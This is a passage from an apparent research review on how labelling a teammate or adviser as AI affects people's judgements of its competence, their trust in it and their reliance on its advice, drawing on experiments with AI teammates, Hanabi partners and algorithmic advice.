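Those differences can be much larger than the average gap between AI and human partners. In Harris-Watson and colleagues' first study, each of the 536 participants thought of a team they had worked in, watched a short video of one of eight AI characters and imagined it joining that team. The characters included IBM's question-answering system Watson, the humanoid robots Pepper and Sophia, and robots from the films *Interstellar* and *Star Wars*. Watson scored 4.38 out of 5 for competence and Pepper 3.05, a difference of about 1.9 standard deviations. Pepper scored higher for warmth, at 3.64 to Watson's 3.11. An experimenter who used Pepper to represent AI in general would therefore reach a very different conclusion from one who used Watson.

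The second study kept the AI constant and changed what it said. Teams of two or three people worked on problem-solving and creativity tasks over Zoom, first by themselves and then with Vero, the supposed AI played by a hidden human. Vero's average competence rating was 3.50 when its script contained only remarks about teamwork. In the three versions that included task information, with or without remarks about teamwork, the average was 4.14, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. Harris-Watson and colleagues excluded from the analysis the 23 people who suspected that Vero was human, most of whom had worked with a Vero that was free to depart from the script.

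The main purpose of both studies was to test whether these impressions predict how willingly people accept an AI newcomer. Harris-Watson and colleagues standardized all measures, so each number below is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in competence or warmth while the other stays the same.

| Outcome | Competence, imagined team | Warmth, imagined team | Competence, real team | Warmth, real team |
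|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting the team's routines | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Recognising the AI's expertise | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Accepting it as a teammate | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.17 |

Perceived competence mattered more than warmth for recognising expertise and for acceptance, and the difference was clearer among the 185 people who had worked with Vero. Acceptance also predicted whether they thought the team could keep working together. If the AI label does lower perceived competence, it should put these outcomes at risk.

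The connection is probably weaker than the numbers indicate, because people filled in all the ratings in one sitting and some of the outcomes are close to being competence ratings themselves. One statement about expertise was that the AI was surely an expert in all aspects of the team's tasks, and one question about acceptance was about confidence in each teammate's ability. Someone who has just called Vero skilful is unlikely to give it a low rating on either. Neither study had a human newcomer for comparison, so they show what follows from a low opinion of an AI, but not whether people have a lower opinion of it than of a person.

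Attig and colleagues had 94 students play Hanabi through a web interface. Each student played two games with another student, two with a rule-based program modelled on human play, and two with a program that had learned the game by playing with the rule-based one. Students learned whether a partner was human or artificial after their two games together but before rating that partner, so the label could affect their ratings but not their play.

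On the six-point cooperativity scale, human partners averaged 4.1, the rule-based program 3.7 and the self-taught program 2.4. Human partners scored only 0.23 standard deviations higher than the rule-based program. The rule-based program scored 1.22 standard deviations higher than the self-taught one, though both had the same label. The self-taught program had adapted to a single partner, and programs trained this way tend to make more mistakes with other partners.

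On individual statements, students rated the rule-based program as predictable as a person (3.7 for both) and slightly less dependable (4.0 against 4.4). The widest gap was in noticing difficulties on the way to the goal, where the program scored 3.4 and human partners 4.2. On the scale for the sense of being a team, the program did not score significantly lower than the human partners.

### What "AI" means at different dates

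A label affects ratings through what people already associate with it, and those associations change. In the flood task, the partner chooses well 80% of the time. Suppose a participant's final estimate weights her expectation at 0.4 and what she sees at 0.6. If she expects 75% from a human and 60% from an AI, she rates the human at 78% and the AI at 72%. If she later comes to expect 85% from an AI, she rates it at 82%, above the human, although the partner's performance and her way of judging it are the same as before.

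The older experiments mostly predate ChatGPT. Harris-Watson and colleagues submitted their paper in May 2022, half a year before its release, and their eight characters fairly represent what people then thought of as "AI". Most of the AI partners in Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis ran on fixed rules or older kinds of machine learning, or were secretly played by humans. The few studies of generative AI they found did not meet their inclusion criteria. Competence ratings did not differ robustly by publication year, but a trend across two decades of earlier systems is a poor guide to how people rate newer ones.

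Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, tracked Americans' associations with AI from May 2023 to August 2024. In most months they asked roughly 1,000 people to complete the sentence "AI is like…", and they collected nearly 12,000 usable metaphors. The answers fell into 20 groups, including tools, brains, gods and thieves. To score how human-like each metaphor was, they used a language model to compare how naturally "he" or "she" could replace "AI" with how naturally "it" could. "He is a teacher" is likelier than "It is a teacher", so "teacher" counts as human-like. They scored warmth and competence by how close the metaphor's wording was to words for each quality.

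The metaphors generally portrayed AI as warm and competent. Over the sixteen months, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, but Cheng and colleagues report no such rise for competence. Nobody in the survey compared AI with a colleague, though, and people who liken AI to a brain may still not want it in charge of a task such as directing rescue boats.

More recent comparisons with humans come mainly from customer service. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues, 2026) updated the large collection of studies assembled for *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) and analysed 1,191 effect sizes. Customers still tended to see robots, chatbots and algorithms less favourably than human staff, but the gap depended on what could go wrong in the task. *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation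 on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026) covered 95 articles and 82,751 participants and also found less favourable responses to AI on average.

Miederer and colleagues distinguish three kinds of risk. Financial advice carries functional risk, because the result may disappoint. Private tutoring carries psychological risk, because a wrong answer can hurt the pupil's self-esteem. Checking in at a busy hotel carries social risk, because bystanders may watch the customer fumble. Functional and psychological risk mostly narrowed the gap in perceived competence, while social risk mostly widened it. On psychologically risky tasks, customers did not see the automated agent as less competent. Miederer and colleagues suggest that people value a machine's consistency when results matter, and are glad that it cannot judge them when they feel exposed. When others are watching,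 they may blame the machine for their own clumsiness.

This pattern fits the theory that people hold separate beliefs about machines and apply them task by task. The same data also cast some doubt on the idea that an AI must look human to seem able, because impressions of human-likeness, warmth and competence appeared to arise together, with no sign that human-likeness had to come first. The evidence is indirect for teams, since a customer wants a service from the agent and can usually leave, whereas a teammate shares the result. The researchers also sorted existing studies by risk rather than assigning risk at random, so other differences between a tutoring session and a hotel lobby may explain part of the pattern.

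Even with newer systems, people feel less close to a partner they believe is an AI. Kleinert and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that an AI could create more closeness than a human partner in emotional conversations, but only when it was labelled as human. PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* reports that the labelling study included 334 people, who felt less close to a partner labelled as AI whether it was really a machine or a person. The label may not affect judgements of competence in the same way, since someone could feel distant from an AI and still think it excellent at analysis.

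In the most favourable of these newer results, people rated AI and human partners as equally competent on tasks where people fear being judged. But equal ratings mean less than they did when experimenters matched the partners' performance. Zhou and colleagues note that some AI systems now surpass people on tests of knowledge and of judgement in everyday situations. If such a system chose well nine times in ten in the flood task, a human partner might choose well only seven times in ten. Participants who then rated both at 75% would show no gap between the labels, but would still underrate the AI by fifteen percentage points.

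## Whether a lower judgement of competence means less trust

People who think less of a partner's ability also tend to trust it less, but only slightly. In the experiments that Zhou and colleagues pooled, AI partners scored nearly half a standard deviation below equally good human partners on perceived competence, but only about a tenth of a standard deviation below on reported trust. When researchers measured trust by people's behaviour, the two kinds of partner scored almost the same.

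### Following a partner and confiding in it

Suppose the participant in the flood task accepts every route her AI partner proposes. Halfway through, she loses track of two boats but doesn't tell the AI because she can't imagine it caring. She has cognitive trust in her partner but no affective trust. With a kind but careless human partner, she might admit the mistake at once but still check every route he suggested.

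Many questionnaires are based on the work of the organisational researcher Daniel McAllister, who separated cognitive from affective trust in 1995. For cognitive trust, people say how far they agree that a teammate's track record gives no reason to doubt that teammate's competence. For affective trust, they say whether they could talk freely to the teammate about difficulties with the project and know that the teammate would want to listen.

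*Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that cognitive and affective trust are highly correlated but that researchers can still tell them apart. It cites an experiment with social robots in which the topic of conversation influenced affective trust and the robot's mistakes influenced cognitive trust. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) says that the feeling that someone is there, a popular explanation for why people trust human-like AI, accounts only for affective trust.

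An AI that seems inept could lose some affective trust as well. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied how competent and how warm a language model seemed. People felt closer to the most competent version than to the least competent one, by 0.41 points on the rating scale, and the difference between the warmest and the coldest version was 0.76 points.

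Whether people feel able to confide in a partner is also a separate question from whether they do. In the nine studies of self-disclosure in Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis, people revealed about as much to AI partners as to human ones.

### A new data analyst called Dawn

In *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) asked 127 people, most of them students, to imagine being the marketing expert in a five-person team at a publishing company. The team was organising an author's book launch and tour, and the work was going well. Then the data analyst moved to another project and a replacement called Dawn joined the team. They told 59 participants that Dawn was an AI data analyst, and told the other 68 only that Dawn was a data analyst.

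Everyone read the same profile of Dawn, apart from the label. It described Dawn as an award-winning analyst who made accurate predictions and learned from feedback, and it quoted former colleagues praising Dawn's reliable results. In both conditions, Dawn's profile omitted the home town and hobbies that were given for the other team members.

On five-point scales, participants rated the AI Dawn less trustworthy than the human Dawn (3.75 against 4.02, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations) and reported less affective trust in it (3.58 against 4.02, or 0.54 standard deviations). Cognitive trust hardly differed (4.24 against 4.28).

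Georganta and Ulfert conclude that people can trust an AI teammate rationally when they presume it to be competent, but find emotional trust harder. The averages fit that conclusion, though the teammate's profile had already largely established its competence. The sample was also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap in cognitive trust runs from about −0.40 to +0.30 standard deviations. The study could therefore have missed a real gap almost as large as the pooled gap in perceived competence.

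The drop in perceived trustworthiness raises another problem for premise 2, because the label seems to have affected trust without first lowering perceived competence. Participants had little doubt about Dawn's ability, so they probably saw the AI as having less integrity or benevolence.

The experiment also included a measure of "trust behaviours", which showed no difference. Participants read about two situations, one of them about dividing up the work for the tour, and picked one of three ways for the team to handle each. Letting a supervisor assign the tasks counted as low trust, letting each member choose their own as medium, and deciding together as high. The average score was 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 4, which left little room for the AI to score lower.

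More seriously, these choices were almost unrelated to every trust rating in the study, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.12. Someone who prefers a supervisor to assign tasks may simply like clear instructions. These choices are very weak evidence about whether people would rely on an AI.

### A student in the part of the AI

In the first of two experiments in *Would you trust an AI team member?* (Georganta and Ulfert, 2024), 247 pairs of students designed a fitness app by text chat, once for students and once for people over 65. Each pair had to agree on one of three options for each of six functions, such as reminders. Only one partner had read the fact that determined each correct option, so the two depended on each other to share facts.

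Each pair had a designer and a software developer. In the human-AI pairs, the developer was a student posing as an AI. All the developers, posing or not, practised the same six rules for writing messages, which Georganta and Ulfert had based on research into chatbots. One rule was to stick to the facts and avoid emotions. The chat showed only each person's role, so the supposed AI had no face, voice or name.

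Designers reported less cognitive trust in the AI developer than in the human one (3.95 against 4.25), a gap of about 0.37 standard deviations. Affective trust was also slightly lower (3.40 against 3.51), but not significantly. This is the reverse of the result with Dawn.

In the main analysis, which combined both kinds of trust, trust was 0.25 points lower in the human-AI pairs. Lower perceived trustworthiness accounted for about half of this drop, 0.13 points. Designers did not see the AI as significantly less similar to themselves, so similarity could not explain the drop.

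This result comes closest in either paper to directly supporting premise 2, but it is fragile. The confidence interval for the 0.13 points only just excludes zero. The paper's table of simple correlations shows almost no relation between the type of pair and perceived trustworthiness (r = 0.01), which is hard to reconcile with the model. Trustworthiness is also broader than competence.

Student developers posing as an AI reported less cognitive trust in their designers than ordinary developers did (3.92 against 4.17) and less affective trust (3.29 against 3.59), although all the developers knew their designers were human. Both gaps are about 0.3 standard deviations. Designers may have written more curtly to a supposed AI, or pretending to be a machine may make it harder to feel part of a team. Either could have changed how the developers behaved, so the designers' lower trust may not be purely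 an effect of the AI label.

It is also uncertain how many designers believed the label. Participants answered control questions about which kind of team they were in, but someone who doubted that the AI was real could still answer correctly.

The second experiment added a marketing expert to form 106 teams of three, and the developer was again either a human or a supposed AI. Georganta and Ulfert averaged the ratings of the other two members, both openly human, and found no significant difference between the two kinds of team in trust in the developer or in the team as a whole. In both kinds, members who trusted their individual teammates more also trusted the team more.

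The table gives the gap in standard deviations for each experiment, calculated from the published test statistics. A minus sign means less trust in the AI.

| | Imagined newcomer (127 people) | Pairs (247) | Teams of three (106) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | −0.05 | −0.37 (significant) | −0.03 |
| Affective trust | −0.54 (significant) | −0.10 | −0.33 |

Georganta and Ulfert suggest that companies might do best to introduce AI teammates where at least two humans already work together, but the data give little support for this. Affective trust fell further in the teams of three than in the pairs, and the result missed significance only because the sample was smaller. The second experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it was about 0.55 or larger. Cognitive trust fell less in the teams of three (−0.03) than in the pairs (−0.37), but chance could produce a difference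 of that size.

A third team member could still affect trust in an AI by vouching for it or complaining about it, which nobody else can do in a pair. In *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member human-AI teams about how trust and distrust spread. A sceptical colleague could lower trust as easily as an enthusiastic one could raise it, so there is no obvious reason to expect larger teams to trust an AI more.

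A precision-weighted average of the three experiments gives a gap of −0.21 for cognitive trust and −0.27 for affective trust, and both intervals exclude zero. Together, the two papers suggest that an AI label slightly lowers both kinds of trust, but they don't show that it lowers one more than the other. Only the study of Dawn supports the claim that people trust an AI cognitively but not affectively.

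### Reported trust and trust in action

The pooled gaps are even smaller, and neither is statistically significant. The gap is g = −0.109 for subjective trust, which is the trust people report, and g = −0.020 for behavioural trust, which includes taking risks with a partner or relying on the partner under uncertainty.

Zhou and colleagues found in a Bayesian analysis that the data on behavioural trust are about 13 times more probable if there is no difference than if there is one, which they count as strong evidence of no difference. For subjective trust the ratio is under three to one, and they say a modest effect is still possible. The subjective trust results also varied a great deal between studies. Chance doesn't explain about 77% of that variation, so some AI partners probably lost trust and others may have gained it.

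People can report more trust in a teammate while remaining guarded. In Qin and colleagues' virtual spacecraft task, participants worked with a supposed AI that was actually a human expert. Their ratings of it, including ratings of trust, improved over three sessions. Yet in every session they made more control movements than members of all-human teams, although the "AI" used its own control about as often as the human in the same seat on those teams. Qin and colleagues think participants were compensating for faults they believed they saw in the "AI". But the human in that seat on the all-human teams was a newcomer, so the extra movements may have been a response to the expert's different style of flying.

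Interviews can reveal things that ratings and actions can miss. In *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?*, members of all-human teams spoke differently about their teammates and teamwork depending on how many of the others they believed were machines. *Getting Along With Autonomous Teammates* (Duan, Weng and colleagues, 2024) used interviews from an eight-hour aircraft simulator experiment to study the social and emotional side of trust. Most of the studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled involved a single session, which gives affective trust in human or AI partners little time to develop.

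### Why a partner can seem less able and still be trusted

Zhou and colleagues interpret their results to mean that people value well-performing AI partners as much as human ones for their usefulness, but less for their own sake. The gap in perceived competence fits this poorly, because competence makes a partner useful. If people think an AI is less competent, they should be warier of depending on it.

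Part of the puzzle disappears if trust changes less than perceived competence does. If each standard deviation of perceived competence changes trust by half a standard deviation, as in the invented chain in the first section, the average competence gap of −0.457 predicts a trust gap of −0.23. That is at the very edge of the confidence interval for subjective trust. For virtual AI partners, the competence gap of −0.233 predicts a trust gap of −0.12, very close to the pooled figure for subjective trust.

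If each standard deviation of trust changes reliance by 0.4, as in that chain, the predicted gaps in behaviour are −0.09 and −0.05, which also fall well inside the confidence interval for behavioural trust. Strong evidence against a sizeable difference is therefore compatible with a weak version of premise 2, in which lower perceived competence reduces trust, but rarely enough to notice.

These predictions depend on which studies produced each average. Zhou and colleagues analysed each response separately, and competence ratings fell most when the AI was a robot or interacted with people face to face. If fewer of the trust studies involved robots or face-to-face interaction, the two averages describe different situations and may not conflict.

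One of their results counts against this as a full explanation. Whether the AI was physical or virtual made a clear difference to perceived competence but no robust difference to trust. If trust followed competence closely, robots should have lost more trust than virtual partners. The test is weak because it compares separate studies that differed in many other ways. A better test would measure perceived competence and trust in the same people, to see whether those who rate an AI as less competent also trust it less.

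A second possibility is that people assume machines have no selfish motives. An AI might lose trust because it seems less able, but regain it because people don't suspect it of taking the easy rescues for itself. Two findings from the meta-analysis fit this idea. People attribute much less agency to AI partners, and it is hard to suspect a partner of scheming if you doubt that it has intentions. People were also more satisfied with an AI than with a human when competing against them (g = 0.49, from six studies), but not significantly so in cooperative tasks. However, satisfaction is different from trust, and people may just find it less painful to lose to a machine.

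Georganta and Ulfert's ratings suggest the opposite. The AI never scored higher than the human on McAllister's affective trust, which includes faith in the other person's good intentions. But an AI may score low because it seems cold, even if no one thinks it would cheat, and the questionnaire can't distinguish coldness from suspected dishonesty.

Shared goals make the idea harder to test. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses Lee and See's definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals". When the whole team shares one score, a human partner has little to gain from selfishness, so seeming unselfish can do little to raise trust in an AI. A direct test would give the partner a private bonus for its own rescues in half of the sessions. If the idea is right, trust in the human partner should fall more than trust in the AI in those sessions.

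The questionnaires may also be at fault. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) warns that surveys written for human colleagues or for simple automation may miss what is particular to human-AI teams, and *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* raises a similar concern about older automation scales. For example, a participant who disagrees that an AI "will want to listen" may think the AI is uncaring, or may think the question makes no sense.

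Georganta and Ulfert had this kind of problem. They dropped two statements from the trustworthiness scale in the study of Dawn and one from the cognitive trust scale in the team experiments, because the answers to them did not fit with the rest. In the team paper, they also give "I can freely share my ideas, feelings, and hopes" as an example of a cognitive trust statement, though it sounds like affective trust. If the scale did contain that statement, part of the measured drop in cognitive trust in the pairs may have been a drop in affective trust.

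A poor scale tends to hide differences. If its scores correlate at only 0.7 with people's real trust, a true gap of 0.30 shows up as about 0.21. But this can't fully explain why the difference in trust was so small. Competence ratings also come from questionnaires, and they did show a gap. Questionnaire statements about caring and listening should make an AI look less trusted than it is, which would enlarge the gap. And the difference was smallest when researchers measured trust by what people do, which involves no questionnaire.

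The last explanation is that many tasks required too little competence for it to matter. Researchers often measure behavioural trust with the trust game, in which one player gives money to another, who decides how much to return. The second player needs honesty but no particular skill, so a low opinion of an AI's intelligence gives the first player no reason to keep the money. Zhou and colleagues combine this kind of risk-taking with reliance on a partner's work, so their average could hide an effect on reliance alone.

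The team experiments fit this explanation badly, because people evidently can distrust an AI even when its task is easy. The developer only had to read a few facts and pass them on, which takes little ability, yet cognitive trust fell most clearly in the pairs.

People also consider more than competence when deciding whether to trust a teammate. *The Role of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Teammates in Enhancing Team Performance* (2025), a review of 37 papers, credits transparency, explanations and ethical conduct with building trust in AI teammates. How openly an AI explains its choices could outweigh people's first impression of its ability, whether good or bad.

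Wen Duan and colleagues reviewed the literature on trust in AI teammates in *Trusting Autonomous Teammates in Human-AI Teams*, presented in 2025 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. But *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of the wider field, still calls the research fragmented and says that it often deals with single phases of a team's life or single problems such as trust calibration. An experiment to decide between the explanations would have to vary the partner label and how much skill the partner's job requires, then measure perceived competence, both kinds of trust and actual handovers in the same people. If the tasks are the explanation, the AI label should reduce handovers only when the job requires a lot of skill.

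## When people act on a partner's advice or decisions

A participant who thinks poorly of her AI partner may still do what it proposes if she thinks even less of her own judgement. Premise 3, that lower trust lowers reliance, leaves out this comparison. It also fits poorly with several experiments in which people gave identical advice more weight when they thought it came from a machine.

### The reliance rule

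The simplest rule for a participant who wants as many right answers as possible is to follow her partner whenever she believes it is more accurate than she is. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) made this comparison central to their explanation of why people use automated aids in *A Framework of Automation Use*. They call the result of the comparison the aid's perceived utility, which is high when people think the aid is better than they are and low when they think it is worse.

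Suppose the participant in the flood task chooses well 70% of the time and knows it. Her partner chooses well 80% of the time, but she believes the figure is 65%, so she ignores the partner and scores 70% instead of 80%. Now suppose she has a different partner that chooses well 60% of the time, but she believes the figure is 90%. She follows this partner and scores 60% instead of 70%.

| Her accuracy | What she believes it is | Partner's accuracy | What she believes it is | What she does | Points lost |
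|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 80% | 65% | Ignores the partner | 10 |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | 90% | Follows the partner | 10 |
| 70% | 85% | 80% | 80% | Ignores the partner | 10 |
| 70% | 70% | 80% | 72% | Follows the partner | 0 |

In the third row, she rates her partner exactly right but loses ten points because she overrates herself. In the fourth, she underrates her partner by eight points but loses nothing because she still rates it slightly above herself.

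The fourth row suggests how a label could lower perceived competence without changing reliance. Under this rule, the label changes the decisions only of people who think they are less accurate than a human partner but more accurate than an AI. Suppose participants' estimates of their own accuracy are spread evenly from 40% to 90%. If the AI label lowers their estimate of the partner's accuracy from 80% to 65%, 30% of participants will switch from following the partner to ignoring it. If the label lowers that estimate from 99% to 92%, nobody will switch, because 92% is still higher than any participant's estimate of their own accuracy. People could therefore rate a very capable AI below an equally capable person and still follow it every time.

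The rule uses overall averages, although a participant may know one district of the town much better than the rest. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) makes the comparison for each decision by estimating how likely the person and the AI each are to be right. Showing people these estimates only partly helped. Of those who saw them, 23% doubted them and 25% ignored them. Another version of the system hid the AI's recommendation whenever the person was more likely to be right. Its users got into the habit of deciding alone, and when the AI was more likely to be right, they agreed with it less than the other groups did.

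### Confidence in oneself

Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments in which people knew that an aid was better than they were and still preferred their own answers. Students looked at about 200 slides of the countryside around Fort Sill, a US Army base, for three quarters of a second each. About half of the slides contained a camouflaged soldier. The students said whether they had seen one, then saw the answer of a computer program called a contrast detector. Afterwards, they chose whether to be rewarded for their own answers or the program's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials.

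Of the students who had learned that the program had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues (1999), 67% of students chose their own answers after 200 trials in which the aid had made half as many errors as they had.

Low perceived competence can't easily explain these choices, since the students had seen the scores. When asked for their reasons in one of the experiments, 23% wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Others felt obliged to rely on their own work, and one student thought it would be fairer if the coupons reflected their own performance. Of the students whose aid was another person, 44% gave a moral reason of this kind, compared with 17% of those whose aid was a machine. Whether the aid was a person or a machine therefore affected how students justified their choice, in a way that had little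 to do with ability and favoured the machine. But these students were choosing whose answers would earn them a reward, and they might feel less strongly about deserving the result if they were trying to rescue people from a flood.

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave 100 participants 30 chess puzzles. For each puzzle, participants chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion, settled on a final move and learned how good it was, then rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, poor suggestions from the AI lowered people's confidence in themselves, and this self-confidence drove their decisions to accept or reject its advice. Poor suggestions could therefore make people more willing to follow the AI.

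*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites work by Chong and colleagues as a sign that self-confidence may contribute more to reliance than confidence in the AI does. It adds that people also weigh confidence in themselves against confidence in the aid when they use simpler aids, such as automated reminders and study notes. A study that measures only trust in the partner will therefore miss much of what determines reliance.

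### Identical advice with different labels

The phrase "algorithm aversion" comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). They found that after watching an algorithm make mistakes, people became less likely to choose it over a worse human forecaster. As Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*, participants in the control conditions, who had not seen how well the algorithm or a person performed, chose the algorithm more often than their own judgement or another person's. The original experiments therefore did not find that people distrust algorithms in general, although other researchers have often cited them as evidence of this.

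Logg and colleagues then tested the label directly. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could revise the estimate. Everyone in an experiment received the same advice, which some participants thought came from an algorithm and others from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

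For example, someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 183 pounds and is then advised that he weighs 163. If she changes her answer to 173, she has moved halfway to the advice, so her weight on advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it completely.

| Task | Participants | Weight when labelled "algorithm" | Weight when labelled as human |
|---|---|---|---|
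| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting whether one person would be attracted to another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guessing a person's weight, in a university sample | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

People gave more weight to the algorithm's advice even when predicting romantic attraction, which Logg and colleagues chose as the most subjective task they could think of. The difference in weight was a little over 0.4 standard deviations in three of the experiments and about 0.75 in the one with songs. Another 52 people in the university sample could choose their adviser, and 39 of them chose the algorithm. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for the study of judgement and decision making, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average,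 the researchers expected the human advice to receive 14 points more weight out of 100, but it received about 12 points less.

People relied too little on both kinds of advice. Someone who receives an estimate from one randomly chosen person should generally average it with their own, giving each a weight of 0.5. The advice in the first three experiments should have received more weight than that because it averaged many people's estimates. The algorithm label therefore moved people closer to the right amount of reliance. In the first experiment, the advice was only one pound off the man's true weight, so people who relied on it more also became more accurate.

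These experiments compared the algorithm with anonymous members of the public, who are easier for it to beat than an expert. Promberger and Baron (2006) asked people to imagine that they were patients, and more of them followed a recommendation for an operation when it came from a doctor than when it came from a computer. Logg and colleagues object that this preference might be reasonable, because nobody knows how much weight a single expert's advice deserves. Their own results are the better guide for the flood task, where the human partner is just another participant.

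People's preference for algorithms also shrank in the two situations where they had most reason to be confident in their own judgment. In an experiment with 403 participants, some chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, while others chose between an algorithm's estimate and another person's. The preference was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate. It was also weaker among national security experts who make forecasts regularly. They relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

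In *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms*, Bogert makes a related criticism of earlier research. Those studies mostly compared an algorithm's recommendation with the participant's own belief, which cannot separate distrust of machines from participants' overconfidence in their own judgment. Like Logg and colleagues, Bogert avoids the problem by giving everyone the same advice and attributing it either to an algorithm or to a crowd of people.

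The disagreement predates the names for its two sides. Dijkstra and colleagues (1998) gave people logic problems and found that advice from an "expert system" won more agreement than advice from a person. People kept this preference even after they saw the system make a mistake, as Dijkstra (1999) found. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) compared reliance on automated and human aids in three experiments with nearly 275 students. Logg and colleagues cite those experiments, along with work by Dietvorst and colleagues, as evidence that people turn towards human judgement after seeing a machine err.

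The students did not start with a low opinion of the machine. In one of the soldier experiments, Dzindolet and colleagues told half of the participants that their aid would be the contrast detector and the other half that it would be a previous participant, and warned everyone that the aid was imperfect. On average, students expected about 14 errors in 200 slides from the machine and 46 from the person, so premise 1 was wrong for this task before the work started.

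A high opinion of machines can also do harm. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, 295 people judged whether 80 faces were real or made by AI, with guidance that supposedly came from humans or from an AI. The guidance was right half of the time, no better than chance. Among people who thought it came from an AI, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart. General trust in people made no such difference for those who thought the guidance came from humans. The people who were more positive about AI probably followed the guidance more, as premise 3 predicts when trust is high. But the researchers only measured these attitudes and didn't change them, so something else about these people may explain the difference.

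### Capability and personal treatment

Across all kinds of comparison, people slightly prefer humans to AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations among consumers. They say this aversion depends strongly on context, changes quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, proposes that people prefer AI only when they see it as more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment. If either condition is not met, people are averse to AI, co-author Jackson Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI*. According to MIT Sloan, forecasting a product's sales and identifying the period of a painting both meet the two conditions.

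The analysis covered more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Coders rated how capable AI seems in each situation and how much personal treatment the situation calls for. The table shows the average preference in standard deviations, where a plus sign means people preferred AI. The first column of results splits the situations at the median ratings, the second leaves out eight outliers, and the third leaves out studies of below-median quality.

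| AI's perceived capability | Need for personal treatment | Split at the median | Without outliers | Better studies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | +0.20 | +0.27 | +0.23 |
| High | High | −0.36 | −0.43 | −0.39 |
| Low | High | −0.40 | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| Low | Low | −0.70 | −0.47 | −0.67 |

The main test supports the theory, since only the first row is positive however the researchers run the analysis. A further check in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* rules out the simpler explanation that people just like machines for analytical work. The pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced capability with how much logical reasoning each situation involves.

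In another check, they kept capability as a factor but replaced personal treatment with how emotional the situation was. People preferred humans by about half a standard deviation where AI seemed less capable, whether or not the situation was emotional, and had no clear preference where AI seemed more capable. This is good evidence that perceived capability is linked to preference, which is the part of the theory that premise 3 depends on.

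The two conditions are still only a rough guide to any particular case. In the first row of the table, true effects vary between situations with a standard deviation of about 0.35. If they follow a bell curve around +0.20, people would prefer humans in more than a quarter of the situations where the theory predicts they prefer AI. The theory also doesn't explain why aversion is greatest in the bottom row, where people have little need for personal treatment, although much of that difference disappears without the outliers.

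Coders rated the situations, rather than participants, so the results compare one task with another and can't show whether, on a single task, the people who think least of the AI are the ones who ignore it. The pooled articles date from 2000 to 2022, so a participant's idea of what a machine could do may have been very different from a coder's. Many of the studies measured attitudes, such as whether a hiring procedure seemed fair or a news story credible, without requiring participants to act on a machine's decision.

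Preferences may also have changed since then. ISPR's *People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026) describes research at the Wharton School in which people initially said they would rather take moral advice from a human. They had trouble telling AI advice from human advice, and they trusted the AI's advice more as they encountered more of it.

### An AI teammate presented as a human

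In *Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate*, Guanglu Zhang, Leah Chong, Kenneth Kotovsky and Jonathan Cagan compared AI and human partners as teammates rather than outside advisers. Participants solved chess puzzles or designed trusses (frameworks of connected bars, like those that hold up bridges and roofs). They all had an AI teammate, but the researchers presented it to some of them as human. The researchers also compared a high-performing AI with a low-performing one.

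Participants accepted the teammate's decisions more often when they knew it was an AI, both in chess and in truss design. Chess may be a poor place to look for distrust of machines because chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but computers have no such reputation in truss design.

Despite this behaviour, participants rated the low-performing "human" as more competent and more helpful than the low-performing AI. Premise 1 therefore held for the weak teammate, but the overall effect on reliance was the opposite of what the chain predicts. One possible explanation is that people rate humans and AI by different standards. A participant may think her AI teammate is bad for a computer and her human teammate is decent for a person, and still expect the AI to find better chess moves than she or her human teammate would. The reliance rule depends on that expectation, which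 an ordinary competence rating may not capture.

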